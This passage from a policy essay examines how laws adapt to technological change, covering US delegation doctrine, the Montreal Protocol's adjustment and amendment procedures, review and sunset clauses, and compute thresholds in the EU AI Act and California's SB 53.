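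Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax. When the FCC proposed a contribution rate of 25.2 percent for carriers in early 2022, the group asked it to set the rate at zero. The FCC did not act, and the rate took effect. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the group. It objected to a double delegation, first from Congress to the FCC and then from the FCC to the private company that runs the Universal Service Fund, which is owned by an association of carriers.

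The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) reversed that decision by six votes to three. The challengers wanted Congress to set a maximum rate or amount. Justice Kagan replied that, under their test, a law letting the FCC raise up to $5 trillion would be valid, but one that limited it tightly without giving a number would not. The 1996 law tells the FCC to collect contributions that are "sufficient" for the programme. Kagan read this as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, and gave the example that someone who asks a friend for sufficient food for five people does not expect 500 boxes of pizza.

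The challengers also said the word "evolving" let the FCC redefine the programme as it liked. Kagan answered that if Congress had promised everyone a landline, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could fund different services over time because Congress had fixed the criteria for choosing them.

The FCC won the case but lost some flexibility. Since 1997 it had taken the view that it must consider every criterion but that a service need not meet them all. The Court held that a service must meet every one. The FCC can therefore fund new services as technology changes, but generally only those that most households already buy. The Court left open whether Congress gave enough guidance in two provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services. The FCC has used these provisions to give schools, libraries and health care providers funding for services that do not meet the usual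 criteria.

The ruling makes courts unlikely to strike down many delegations, but Congress must still give more guidance when it delegates more power. It can give little guidance on a narrow technical question but must give much more for a rule that affects the whole economy. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that all three main opinions stressed this requirement and that lower courts may develop it further.

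Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the majority, thought other doctrines now did much to restrain agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute. They also presume that Congress has not let an agency decide matters of great economic and political importance unless the statute clearly does so. An agency that tries to apply an old, general power to an important new technology may therefore lose in court, even if the power is constitutional.

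### The Montreal Protocol's two speeds

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a fast procedure for changing the rules on chemicals already on its lists and a slow one for adding new chemicals. The original treaty covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

Under the current text of *Article 2*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, member countries can "adjust" the limits and deadlines for a listed chemical based on reports from expert panels, which assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Every country must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The countries must try to agree by consensus, but if they fail, the proposal passes with two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing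 countries and the other countries voting.

Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from the rest, so the developing countries cannot pass it alone. An earlier version of the article, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A few rich countries used most of the chemicals, so they had an effective veto.

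An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every member country, including those that voted against it, six months after the United Nations sends out formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it. The countries first used this procedure in London on 29 June 1990, when they replaced a 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. That change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996, and that adjustment took effect the following September. They adopted others on 7 December 1995, which were in force by 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

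Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries can adopt adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, as they did in September 1997, according to a United Nations notice.

The slow procedure became a problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers had adopted to replace the banned chemicals. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. They were not on the treaty's lists, so the member countries could not restrict them through an adjustment. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, but the member countries did not adopt one until 15 October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda.

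The Kigali Amendment needed 20 ratifications, which it reached on 17 November 2017, according to an industry group's page, *Kigali Amendment*. It took effect on 1 January 2019. By then only 65 of the 197 parties had ratified it, according to Cooling Post's *Global HFC phase-down enters into force*, and the United States and China were not among them. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022. By November 2026 the total had reached 176 of 198, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The amendment binds each new party 90 days after it ratifies. Malta, for example, ratified on 19 December 2025 and became bound on 19 March 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

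An adjustment to the CFC deadlines thus bound everyone in under a year, while 22 countries had still not accepted limits on HFCs ten years after Kigali. The practical difference was smaller than the legal one. The EU began cutting HFCs in 2015, before the amendment existed. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all the countries bound by it have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. Asking for each country's consent also let poorer countries negotiate later deadlines and financial help.

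American law had the same gap. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to restrict HFCs under its power over substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not make companies replace HFCs they had already adopted, because HFCs do not deplete ozone. Congress passed a new statute in December 2020.

Now that HFCs are on the treaty's lists, the countries that have ratified the Kigali Amendment can tighten its limits through the faster adjustment procedure. Changing what the treaty covers requires the slower amendment procedure.

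### Schrepel's study of eight EU digital laws

In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, called the EU's delegated acts slow and often politicised in practice. In 2026 he published a study of how well eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024 equip officials to adapt them. The laws cover online platforms, data sharing, computer chips, artificial intelligence, the security of digital products and the computer systems of financial firms.

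Schrepel checked each law against 14 criteria in four groups. The first group covers information, such as whether regulators must monitor the law's effects. Another covers what triggers a change, such as a fixed review date or a measurable indicator. The remaining criteria cover what officials can change and by what procedure, and who learns from experience and proposes changes.

| Feature | Where Schrepel found it |
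|---|---|
| Duty to collect data on the law's effects | Most of the laws |
| Timetable for reviews, typically every three to five years | Nearly all |
| Commission power to issue delegated or implementing acts | Common, though the scope varies |
| Defined indicators for judging the law | Chips Act and AI Act |
| Continuous access to companies' data | Digital Services Act |
| A body with the task of proposing changes | AI Act |
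| Anyone but the Commission able to start a revision | None |

The Chips Act, which subsidises semiconductor production, has the kind of indicators he means. An annex lists them, including private investment and the amount of venture capital reaching small firms, and the body that runs the programme must report on them every year. Most of the other laws only require the Commission to evaluate their effects.

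Schrepel mainly objects that everything depends on the Commission. It has to notice that a law is going wrong, work out why and propose the remedy, while the national authorities that see the problems first can only advise. He would let national governments representing at least 35 percent of the EU's population demand a review. He also wants measurable indicators to trigger reviews automatically, and would require each review either to propose changes or to justify leaving the law alone.

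The study scored the text of the laws and did not measure what happened under them. Several of the laws were only two or three years old, so there was little to measure. The unconfirmed American reviews in McCray and colleagues' work also suggest that a review date in a statute is weak evidence that anyone will revise the law.

Some of the criteria are also of little help in judging drafting. Schrepel credits six of the laws with setting no limit on what a later revision could change, but legislators can rewrite any law if they have the votes. He criticises the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, because their review clauses do not authorise the Commission to propose amendments, but the EU treaties already let it propose legislation. Much of the Commission's monopoly on proposing changes also comes from the treaties, so the drafters of an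 individual law could not simply remove it. They could oblige the Commission to respond when national authorities ask for a change.

### Predictability, accountability and capture

In *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) accept that a law on a fast-moving technology needs some flexibility. But they warn that delegated acts and similar tools make it harder for people to know what the law will require. They also point out that Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915 still works, despite enormous changes in how people do business. Courts have been able to apply its general terms to new situations, so some laws may not need a power of amendment.

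Schrepel replies that people can cope with changing rules if they know in advance what will trigger a change and how it will happen. He compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists without confusing anyone. The comparison is weak, because manufacturers, unlike cyclists, have to plan years ahead. The Montreal Protocol is a better example, because companies can learn of a proposed adjustment at least six months before the vote and have at least six more months before it takes effect. That delay is acceptable when a chemical does its damage over decades, but it could be too long for an urgent danger.

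Critics also object that delegation moves decisions to people whom nobody elected. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in the universal service case, argued that only Congress may decide which taxes Americans pay and at what rates. The Fifth Circuit had worried that the public could not tell whether to blame Congress, the FCC or the private company for the charge on their phone bills. Kavanaugh answered that most agencies work under an elected President. He saw a serious problem only with independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss.

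The EU relies more on vetoes, but a veto is useful only if somebody is watching and can gather enough votes. Technical rules attract little public attention, which also makes capture easier, where the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator.

Europe's limits on diesel pollution illustrate both problems. EU legislators had capped nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre, but cars that passed in the laboratory emitted far more on the road. The Commission and a committee of national officials had to design a road test, under an older version of the delegated-act procedure. In October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, the committee agreed to let cars emit up to 2.1 times the limit at first, or 168 milligrams. That was looser than the Commission had proposed. Officials said that manufacturers needed time and that portable measuring equipment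 was imprecise. A motion in Parliament to veto the measure won 317 votes but needed 376. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 an EU court held that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by legislators. A higher court overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to bring the case.

The American fund has a similar weakness. Most of the private company's directors represent carriers and other industry interests, or groups that benefit from the subsidies, such as schools and libraries. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement was constitutional because the FCC could reject the company's figures, however rarely it did so, but having that power does not guarantee that the FCC will supervise the company carefully.

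### Annexes and core definitions

The last difficulty is that delegated powers usually do not extend to a law's main definitions. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission can change which products are on the lists that trigger stricter checks, but it cannot change the basic terms that decide what the law covers. It also cannot change the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

Legislators have good reason to keep control of definitions, which determine who has to obey the law. But technological shifts often undermine those definitions, as happened with the MP3 player, internet calls and HFCs. Powers to amend annexes are better suited to steady improvements, such as a new charging port or a cheaper substitute for a listed chemical.

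Schrepel would let officials revise even fundamental concepts if they followed a stricter procedure. For example, officials could draft a rule that takes effect only if legislators approve it. Kavanaugh has suggested something similar for independent agencies. Britain used this procedure for its 2015 regulations on mitochondrial donation to prevent disease, which kept elected politicians responsible without requiring a new Act. But this was possible only because Parliament had planned for the technique in advance.

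## Review clauses and sunset clauses

A delegated power lets officials change a rule, but it does not require them to check whether the rule needs changing. Legislatures use review clauses and sunset clauses to force that check.

Review clauses and sunset clauses differ in what happens if nobody acts. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule at set times, but the rule stays in force unless it is changed. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires unless it is renewed. Delay therefore helps those who like the existing rule in the first case and those who would rather have no rule in the second. To renew an expiring law, its supporters have to assemble a majority again, and opponents can ask for concessions. Some regimes mix the two, as Europe's telecoms framework does with its periodic market reviews.

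### The 2010 survey of American reviews

Presidents of both parties have told American agencies to re-examine their old rules. Jimmy Carter did so in 1978 and Ronald Reagan in 1981, and in 1992 George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to find rules it could drop. McCray and colleagues found a public record of only the 1992 exercise, and a senior Republican adviser on regulation later wrote that it was hard to point to specific changes that resulted.

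The researchers took eleven initiatives from a summary of the 1992 reports, which covered nearly 40 agencies. Lawyers, agency staff and others suggested twelve more, and the researchers added nine government-wide efforts, for a total of 32.

They then checked whether each initiative had actually happened and whether it had dealt with the substance of existing rules, not just with paperwork. More than half of the 32 failed, including the six promised review cycles that the researchers could not confirm. They also found no sign that the Federal Aviation Administration had carried out a plan to regularly ask the public to name the agency's three worst rules. In another case, the public named 71 rules that needed attention and the White House budget office picked 23 for agencies to defend in writing, but the office had apparently dropped the effort by 2004.

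The other test was whether an initiative amounted to planned adaptation, which required new evidence as well as a promise of review. Some agencies had dropped rules without studying their effects, while others had studied the effects and left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

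Five programmes passed both tests.

| Programme | Where new evidence comes from | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality limits | Reviews of research, checked by outside scientists | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Aircraft safety | Accident investigations by a separate safety board | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Drug safety | Reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale | Food and Drug Administration |
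| Human nutrition standards | Expert panels of the National Academies | Agencies that write food labels and dietary advice |
| Animal nutrition standards | Expert panels of the National Academies | States that regulate animal feed |

The aviation programme has no review date. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each accident, so a new kind of failure leads to a review whenever it happens. The board was originally part of the Department of Transportation. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations, and Congress made it independent in 1975. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them.

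The other programmes were less secure. Drug monitoring depended on busy doctors to suspect that a drug had harmed a patient and to report it. Experts reviewed human nutrition standards about every five years until the programme lost its core funding in 1995. After that, organisers had to find sponsors for each review, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies to sponsor it, two of them Canadian.

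How many programmes count as planned adaptation depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Oye (2016) listed four in *Lessons of the Past*, a set of slides based on the same survey, leaving out aviation and drugs and adding a review of radiation standards. He also noted that the survey could establish the results of only 14 of the 32 initiatives. An unconfirmed review may still have taken place, but one that left no trace is unlikely to have changed much.

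Agencies told McCray and colleagues that they avoided reviews because new rules already stretched their budgets, changing an old rule can look like weakness, and it may seem unfair to punish a firm for breaking a rule that the agency might soon relax. More surprisingly, outside groups rarely pressed for reviews. The researchers guess that firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect firms to outspend them if an old dispute reopens. Where planned adaptation existed, somebody outside the agency had usually imposed it.

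Trans fats show what can happen without a scheduled review. The FDA accepted these artificially hardened fats as safe in 1976 and set no date to review that decision. In 1993 a large study of American nurses linked them to heart disease. The agency did not require labels until 2003 or move towards a ban until 2013. Oye estimates that the delay caused between 7,000 and 30,000 deaths a year.

### Air quality and ever finer particles

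The Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress required it to review each limit every five years. Negotiators added this requirement at the last minute while reconciling the House and Senate bills.

In each review, the agency's research staff first summarise the evidence on a pollutant's health effects. An outside committee of scientists then checks that the summary is accurate and up to date. After that, policy staff consider whether to recommend a new limit, and the head of the agency decides. This order is meant to settle what the science shows before anyone argues about what to do.

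The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after someone sued. In 1994 the American Lung Association sued over the overdue review of particles, and a judge ordered the agency to finish it. Congress had put the deadline in a statute and let citizens sue to enforce it, so the agency could be late but could not quietly drop the review. By contrast, many of the promises that McCray and colleagues could not confirm were policy statements.

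The particle reviews changed what the agency measured as well as how much it allowed. Its first limit, in 1971, covered the total weight of particles in the air, because the concern then was visible smoke. Studies later found that smaller particles do more harm because they travel deeper into the lungs. From 1987 the agency counted only particles up to 10 micrometres across, roughly a seventh of the width of a human hair, and in 1997 it added a limit for those up to 2.5 micrometres. Under the original measure, a city could have complied by reducing coarse dust, which weighs the most, while leaving the most dangerous particles in the air. American officials had a similar problem with their rating for computer exports.

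Better evidence made the changes possible. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed more than 8,000 adults and adjusted for smoking, weight, education and exposure at work. It found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. A follow-up covering 1990 to 1998, when the air in several of the cities was improving, found that the risk of death fell as particle levels fell.

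Congress then gave the agency more money for particle research than it had requested, and the National Academies advised it on how to spend the money over ten years. Researchers knew that another review was coming and could aim their work at the questions it would cover. McCray and colleagues see this as a main advantage of planned adaptation, since few people pay for research on a question that the government treats as closed. The answers mattered because particle controls produced about two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation. The budget office attributed about three-quarters of those benefits to the Clean Air Act, and by one estimate particles accounted for 90 percent of that share.

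But the review clause covered only the limits on outdoor air. In 1990 Congress had capped sulphur dioxide from power stations to prevent acid rain, before anyone appreciated how much harm was done by the fine particles it turns into. By 2005, according to Oye, the expected cost of removing a ton had fallen from about $550 to about $250, while the known benefits had grown greatly. The law did not require anyone to reconsider the cap. The agency tried to tighten it through a regulation that year, but a court ruled against the regulation in 2008.

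Separating science from policy has not kept politics out of the reviews. The head of the agency appoints the science committee, and in 2018 the agency disbanded an advisory panel of particle specialists. In 2020 the agency left the limit on fine particles unchanged. It reopened that decision within months of the next president taking office, and in 2024 it lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In 2025, after another change of president, it asked a court to throw out the new limit.

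### Drug user fees: a deadline that Congress keeps

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their products. In return, the agency commits to deadlines. The fees supplement congressional funding and may not replace it. The authority to collect them expires after five years unless Congress renews it, as it did in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022.

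FDA drug reviews have become much faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports an average of more than 29 months in 1992 and a median of 12 months for a standard application today. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants the user fees renewed, and the fees are unlikely to be the only cause, but Congress's researchers also report that the FDA used them to hire reviewers and cut review times.

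Congress has used each renewal to make other reforms. The 1997 law also created the single licence for biologics. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks, Congress gave the agency power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale. The 2012 law had ten other parts, including new fees for generic drugs and biosimilars and measures on drug shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2013). The Congressional Research Service (2008) observed that renewals had dealt with issues that Congress had not needed to address, or had not recognised, in earlier versions of the law.

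Work on renewing the FDA's authority to collect user fees starts long before that authority expires. The FDA negotiates with industry and publishes the commitments it proposes to make, and Congress then writes the bill. The present authority ends on 30 September 2027, and the agency had released its proposals for the next five years by August 2026, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. One proposal is a meeting about a company's factory three to six months before the company applies for approval, because manufacturing problems are a leading cause of delay. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that an FDA official said in November that the results of the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal.

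A deadline can also lead legislators to drop reforms. In 2022 Congress could not agree on several additions, including stronger oversight of laboratory tests. It passed a renewal without them, which the President signed on 30 September, the last day of the old authority. Some of the additions became law that December in a spending bill, but the one on laboratory tests did not.

### The Export Administration Act: an expiry without consequences

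American controls on exports of civilian goods with military uses also rested on a temporary law. Congress passed the first peacetime version in 1949 and renewed it seven times by 1965, mostly without changes. Members then began to disagree about how much to restrict trade with communist countries, and from 1972 the law repeatedly expired before they agreed on a new one.

Each time, the President kept the controls in force under emergency powers, at first using a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. When Congress replaced that law's peacetime powers in 1977, the administration proposed making the export law permanent. Congress refused because it wanted to review such important legislation periodically. But the committee report on that year's new emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, noted that a president could use it if the export law lapsed. Harris and Bialos (1985),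 in *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*, conclude that Congress knowingly allowed the problem to continue.

The law lapsed again in October 1983 and, after two short extensions, in March 1984. Negotiators from the House and Senate spent seven months on a replacement and agreed on nearly everything except whether the Defense Department should review some exports to friendly countries and whether to restrict dealings with South Africa. The Senate offered to give up the Defense Department review if the House gave up its ban on bank loans to the South African government, but the House refused. Congress renewed the law in 1985.

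The Export Administration Act lapsed in 1990 and again in 1994. From then until 2018, apart from about ten months in 2000 and 2001, export controls depended on emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The emergency law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. Presidents cited the expiry of the Act, a domestic statute, as such a threat and renewed the emergency every year. Harris and Bialos doubted that this met the test but expected that judges would not question it.

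The arrangement let the Commerce Department keep licensing exports and rewriting its lists, but Fergusson (2009) describes several drawbacks in *The Export Administration Act*. Enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy marshals. Penalties were lower until Congress raised them in 2007. Companies worried that outsiders could obtain the confidential information in their licence applications, and American diplomats had to urge Russia and China to strengthen their export laws when the American one had expired. Presidents could also ignore limits that Congress had written into the old law, as President Clinton did for encryption in 1996.

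Nearly everyone agreed that this was unsatisfactory. The Senate Banking Committee's report *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001) called the emergency law "a poor instrument" for the purpose. The committee's bill had an unusual sunset clause, under which the new law would end in September 2004 unless the President reported on how it was working and either proposed changes or certified that it needed none. Congress could have required a review this way without having to vote again. The Senate passed the bill by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September 2001. In the House, one committee added 35 amendments, another amended the bill further, and it advanced no further.

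Congress replaced the law in 2018, when worry about China had brought the two sides closer together. It put the Export Control Reform Act into the defence bill it passes every year, and kept existing rules in force until officials changed them. The new act has no expiry date, but it requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that may need controls, so officials now have the duty to look again.

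### Why one deadline worked

| | Drug user fees | Export controls before 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What a lapse would stop | Fees that pay for about two-thirds of drug review | Very little, once the President declared an emergency |
| Who wanted renewal | The FDA, drug companies and patient groups, largely on agreed terms | Exporters who wanted looser controls and security hawks who wanted tighter ones |
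| Fallback | Fees left over from earlier years | Emergency powers with no practical time limit |

The lapses began when members of Congress disagreed over policy. The fallback alone does not explain them, because the 1917 emergency law was available throughout the 1950s and 1960s, when Congress renewed the export law on time. The fallback does explain why the disagreement could last so long, since exporters could still get licences, the Pentagon still had its controls, and neither side lost much by waiting for a better bill.

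Drug companies, by contrast, would face slower reviews almost at once if the law lapsed, and the FDA would have to plan layoffs. The companies and the FDA had also settled most of their differences before Congress began to vote. Sunset clauses therefore seem to work best on laws that powerful groups broadly want to keep. A law that restrains an industry without giving it anything in return would lack this support, and its opponents could end it by blocking a vote on renewal.

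### Sunset laws in the states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. These laws usually set a timetable for reviewing agencies. Texas reviews most of its agencies about every twelve years. Staff study the agency, and a commission made up mainly of legislators holds hearings and recommends changes. The agency then begins to close unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

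Enthusiasm for sunset laws faded quickly. Richard Kearney, a political scientist who surveyed the states in 1990, found that about a third of those with such laws had repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time and money, few members of the public took part, and participants were often lobbyists for the trades the agencies regulated. The agencies that legislatures abolished were mostly small or inactive. Texas has kept its system and uses it mainly to reorganise agencies, though it has closed about forty outright since 1977.

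The threat of closure can also become a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor held up a routine bill to continue the state's medical board, which licenses doctors, because he wanted the House to pass a bill about which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

Similarly, *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel, 2015) found that adding a sunset clause made bills in the 2007 to 2009 US Congress more likely to pass. Doubtful members can presumably accept a law more easily if it will end. That may be useful when legislators know little about a new technology, but it means that sunset clauses can produce laws that would not otherwise exist, the opposite of what their early supporters hoped for.

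Expiry dates are also easy to ignore when funding continues. Congress authorises many federal programmes for a few years and funds them separately. In the 2024 fiscal year, it provided more than $500 billion for programmes whose authorisations had expired.

### Lobbying, investment and routine renewal

Every renewal gives interest groups another chance to influence a law. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law professor, argues that temporary tax breaks let legislators attract campaign money each time an expiry date approaches. Congress extended the tax credit for business research more than a dozen times between 1981 and 2015 before making it permanent. Lobbyists work on permanent laws too, but with an expiry date they know when Congress must pass a bill to keep the law in force, and they can try to shape that bill. The concern is greater with drug fees, because the companies negotiate terms with the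 agency that judges their products. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* reports that Congress revisits this conflict of interest and the balance between speed and safety at each renewal.

Expiry dates can also discourage investment. Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse three times between 1999 and 2004, and each time new construction fell by at least 73 percent in the following year. A wind farm takes years to plan, so developers rushed to finish before the deadline and then largely stopped. Reviews create less uncertainty because the old rule stays in force in the meantime, but firms still have to guess the result. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, argues that planning the review in advance helps, because a rule that nobody revisits may eventually need an abrupt overhaul.

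A review clause works well only if the review is based on evidence. In 2012 the American government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised to review those for the later years, with a decision due by April 2018. Petrol had become much cheaper than officials had assumed, so there was good reason to review the targets. The Obama administration confirmed them in January 2017, a week before leaving office and more than a year early. The Trump administration reopened the review two months later, rejected the targets in 2018 and replaced them with weaker ones in 2020. Knowing the review's deadline did not let carmakers predict its outcome.

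The opposite risk is that renewal becomes a habit. Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in two days in 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. It renewed or re-enacted the law for a quarter of a century and then replaced it with a permanent one. In the United States, Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

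One of the two powers that it left temporary let investigators demand business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed that power several times while most of the public and many members did not know about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection.

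## How frontier AI rules have coped with their first technical shifts

The first laws on frontier AI combine broad definitions, numerical thresholds, delegated powers and scheduled reviews. They have already faced two technological shifts. While the European Union was still negotiating a law that sorted AI systems by purpose, companies began selling general-purpose models. Developers then learned to make models more capable without increasing training compute, which several laws use to decide which models to cover.

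### A draft organised by purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by "intended purpose", the use that the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) had in mind. It banned a few uses and listed others as high-risk in an annex, under eight headings that included hiring, education and policing. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to check their training data, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. It placed few or no duties on providers of most other systems.

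This suited software built for one job. A company that sold a program for ranking job applicants knew that the program was high-risk and what data had gone into it. A large language model can rank applicants, write poems and answer medical questions, even if its developer intended none of these uses. If a small recruitment firm built a ranking tool on such a model, the firm could become the provider and have to document training data it had never seen. The developer, which had that information, might have no such duty because it had never declared a high-risk purpose.

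The draft gave the Commission delegated powers, but the Commission could not have used them to cover models with no particular use. It could update an annex of AI techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, to keep up with new ones. It could also add high-risk uses, but only under the eight existing headings.

The EU's governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021. They agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted to apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and let the Commission settle the details. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models". France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and suggested codes of conduct instead. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose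 AI models, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The EU could fix this because the Act was still a draft. If legislators had adopted the 2021 text quickly, they would have needed a new law to change it, as they did when internet calls fell outside the telecoms definition.

### The 10^25 presumption

The new chapter sets two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two of these. If a model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

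Under the EU AI Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed would need about a year to do that much work.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the test or will meet it. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission must consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. A provider can ask for reassessment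 six months after designation.

The AI Act's drafters foresaw that a fixed quantity of computing would go out of date. They gave the Commission a delegated power to change the 10^25 figure, add benchmarks and indicators, and amend the annex of criteria. Article 51 directs the Commission to act when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by three months.

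The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also interpret the threshold, counting the computing used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

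The Commission must check the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. It must report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. No separate deadline applies to the 10^25 figure, so the Commission has to notice when it needs changing.

### The 2026 delay

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties once it had confirmed that enough standards and guidance existed, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and the 2026 changes postponed the duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies now have certainty about the dates, but legislators will have to act again if the standards are still missing.

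The 2026 law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission must review the list of bans every year but cannot amend it, so adding this ban required a new law. The law also gave the Commission's AI Office supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it did not change the 10^25 presumption.

### How California lost its power to update definitions

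California's legislators started with a stronger update power than they eventually enacted. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model, subject to a board's approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and warning that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

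Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended ways to revise thresholds over time and, if necessary, replace the metrics behind them. Meanwhile, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was promoting a narrower bill, SB 53. One version let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the bill would keep up with new technology, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

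By September 2025, the bill no longer contained that power. The committee's later analysis (California Assembly, 2025) lists its removal among several changes intended to satisfy opponents. Other amendments dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. That exclusion became important the following year.

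SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses three definitions:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
- A *frontier developer* has trained such a model or has begun to.
- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

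Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a model's original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 8 × 10^25, is below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer later spends another 3 × 10^25 on an improved version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

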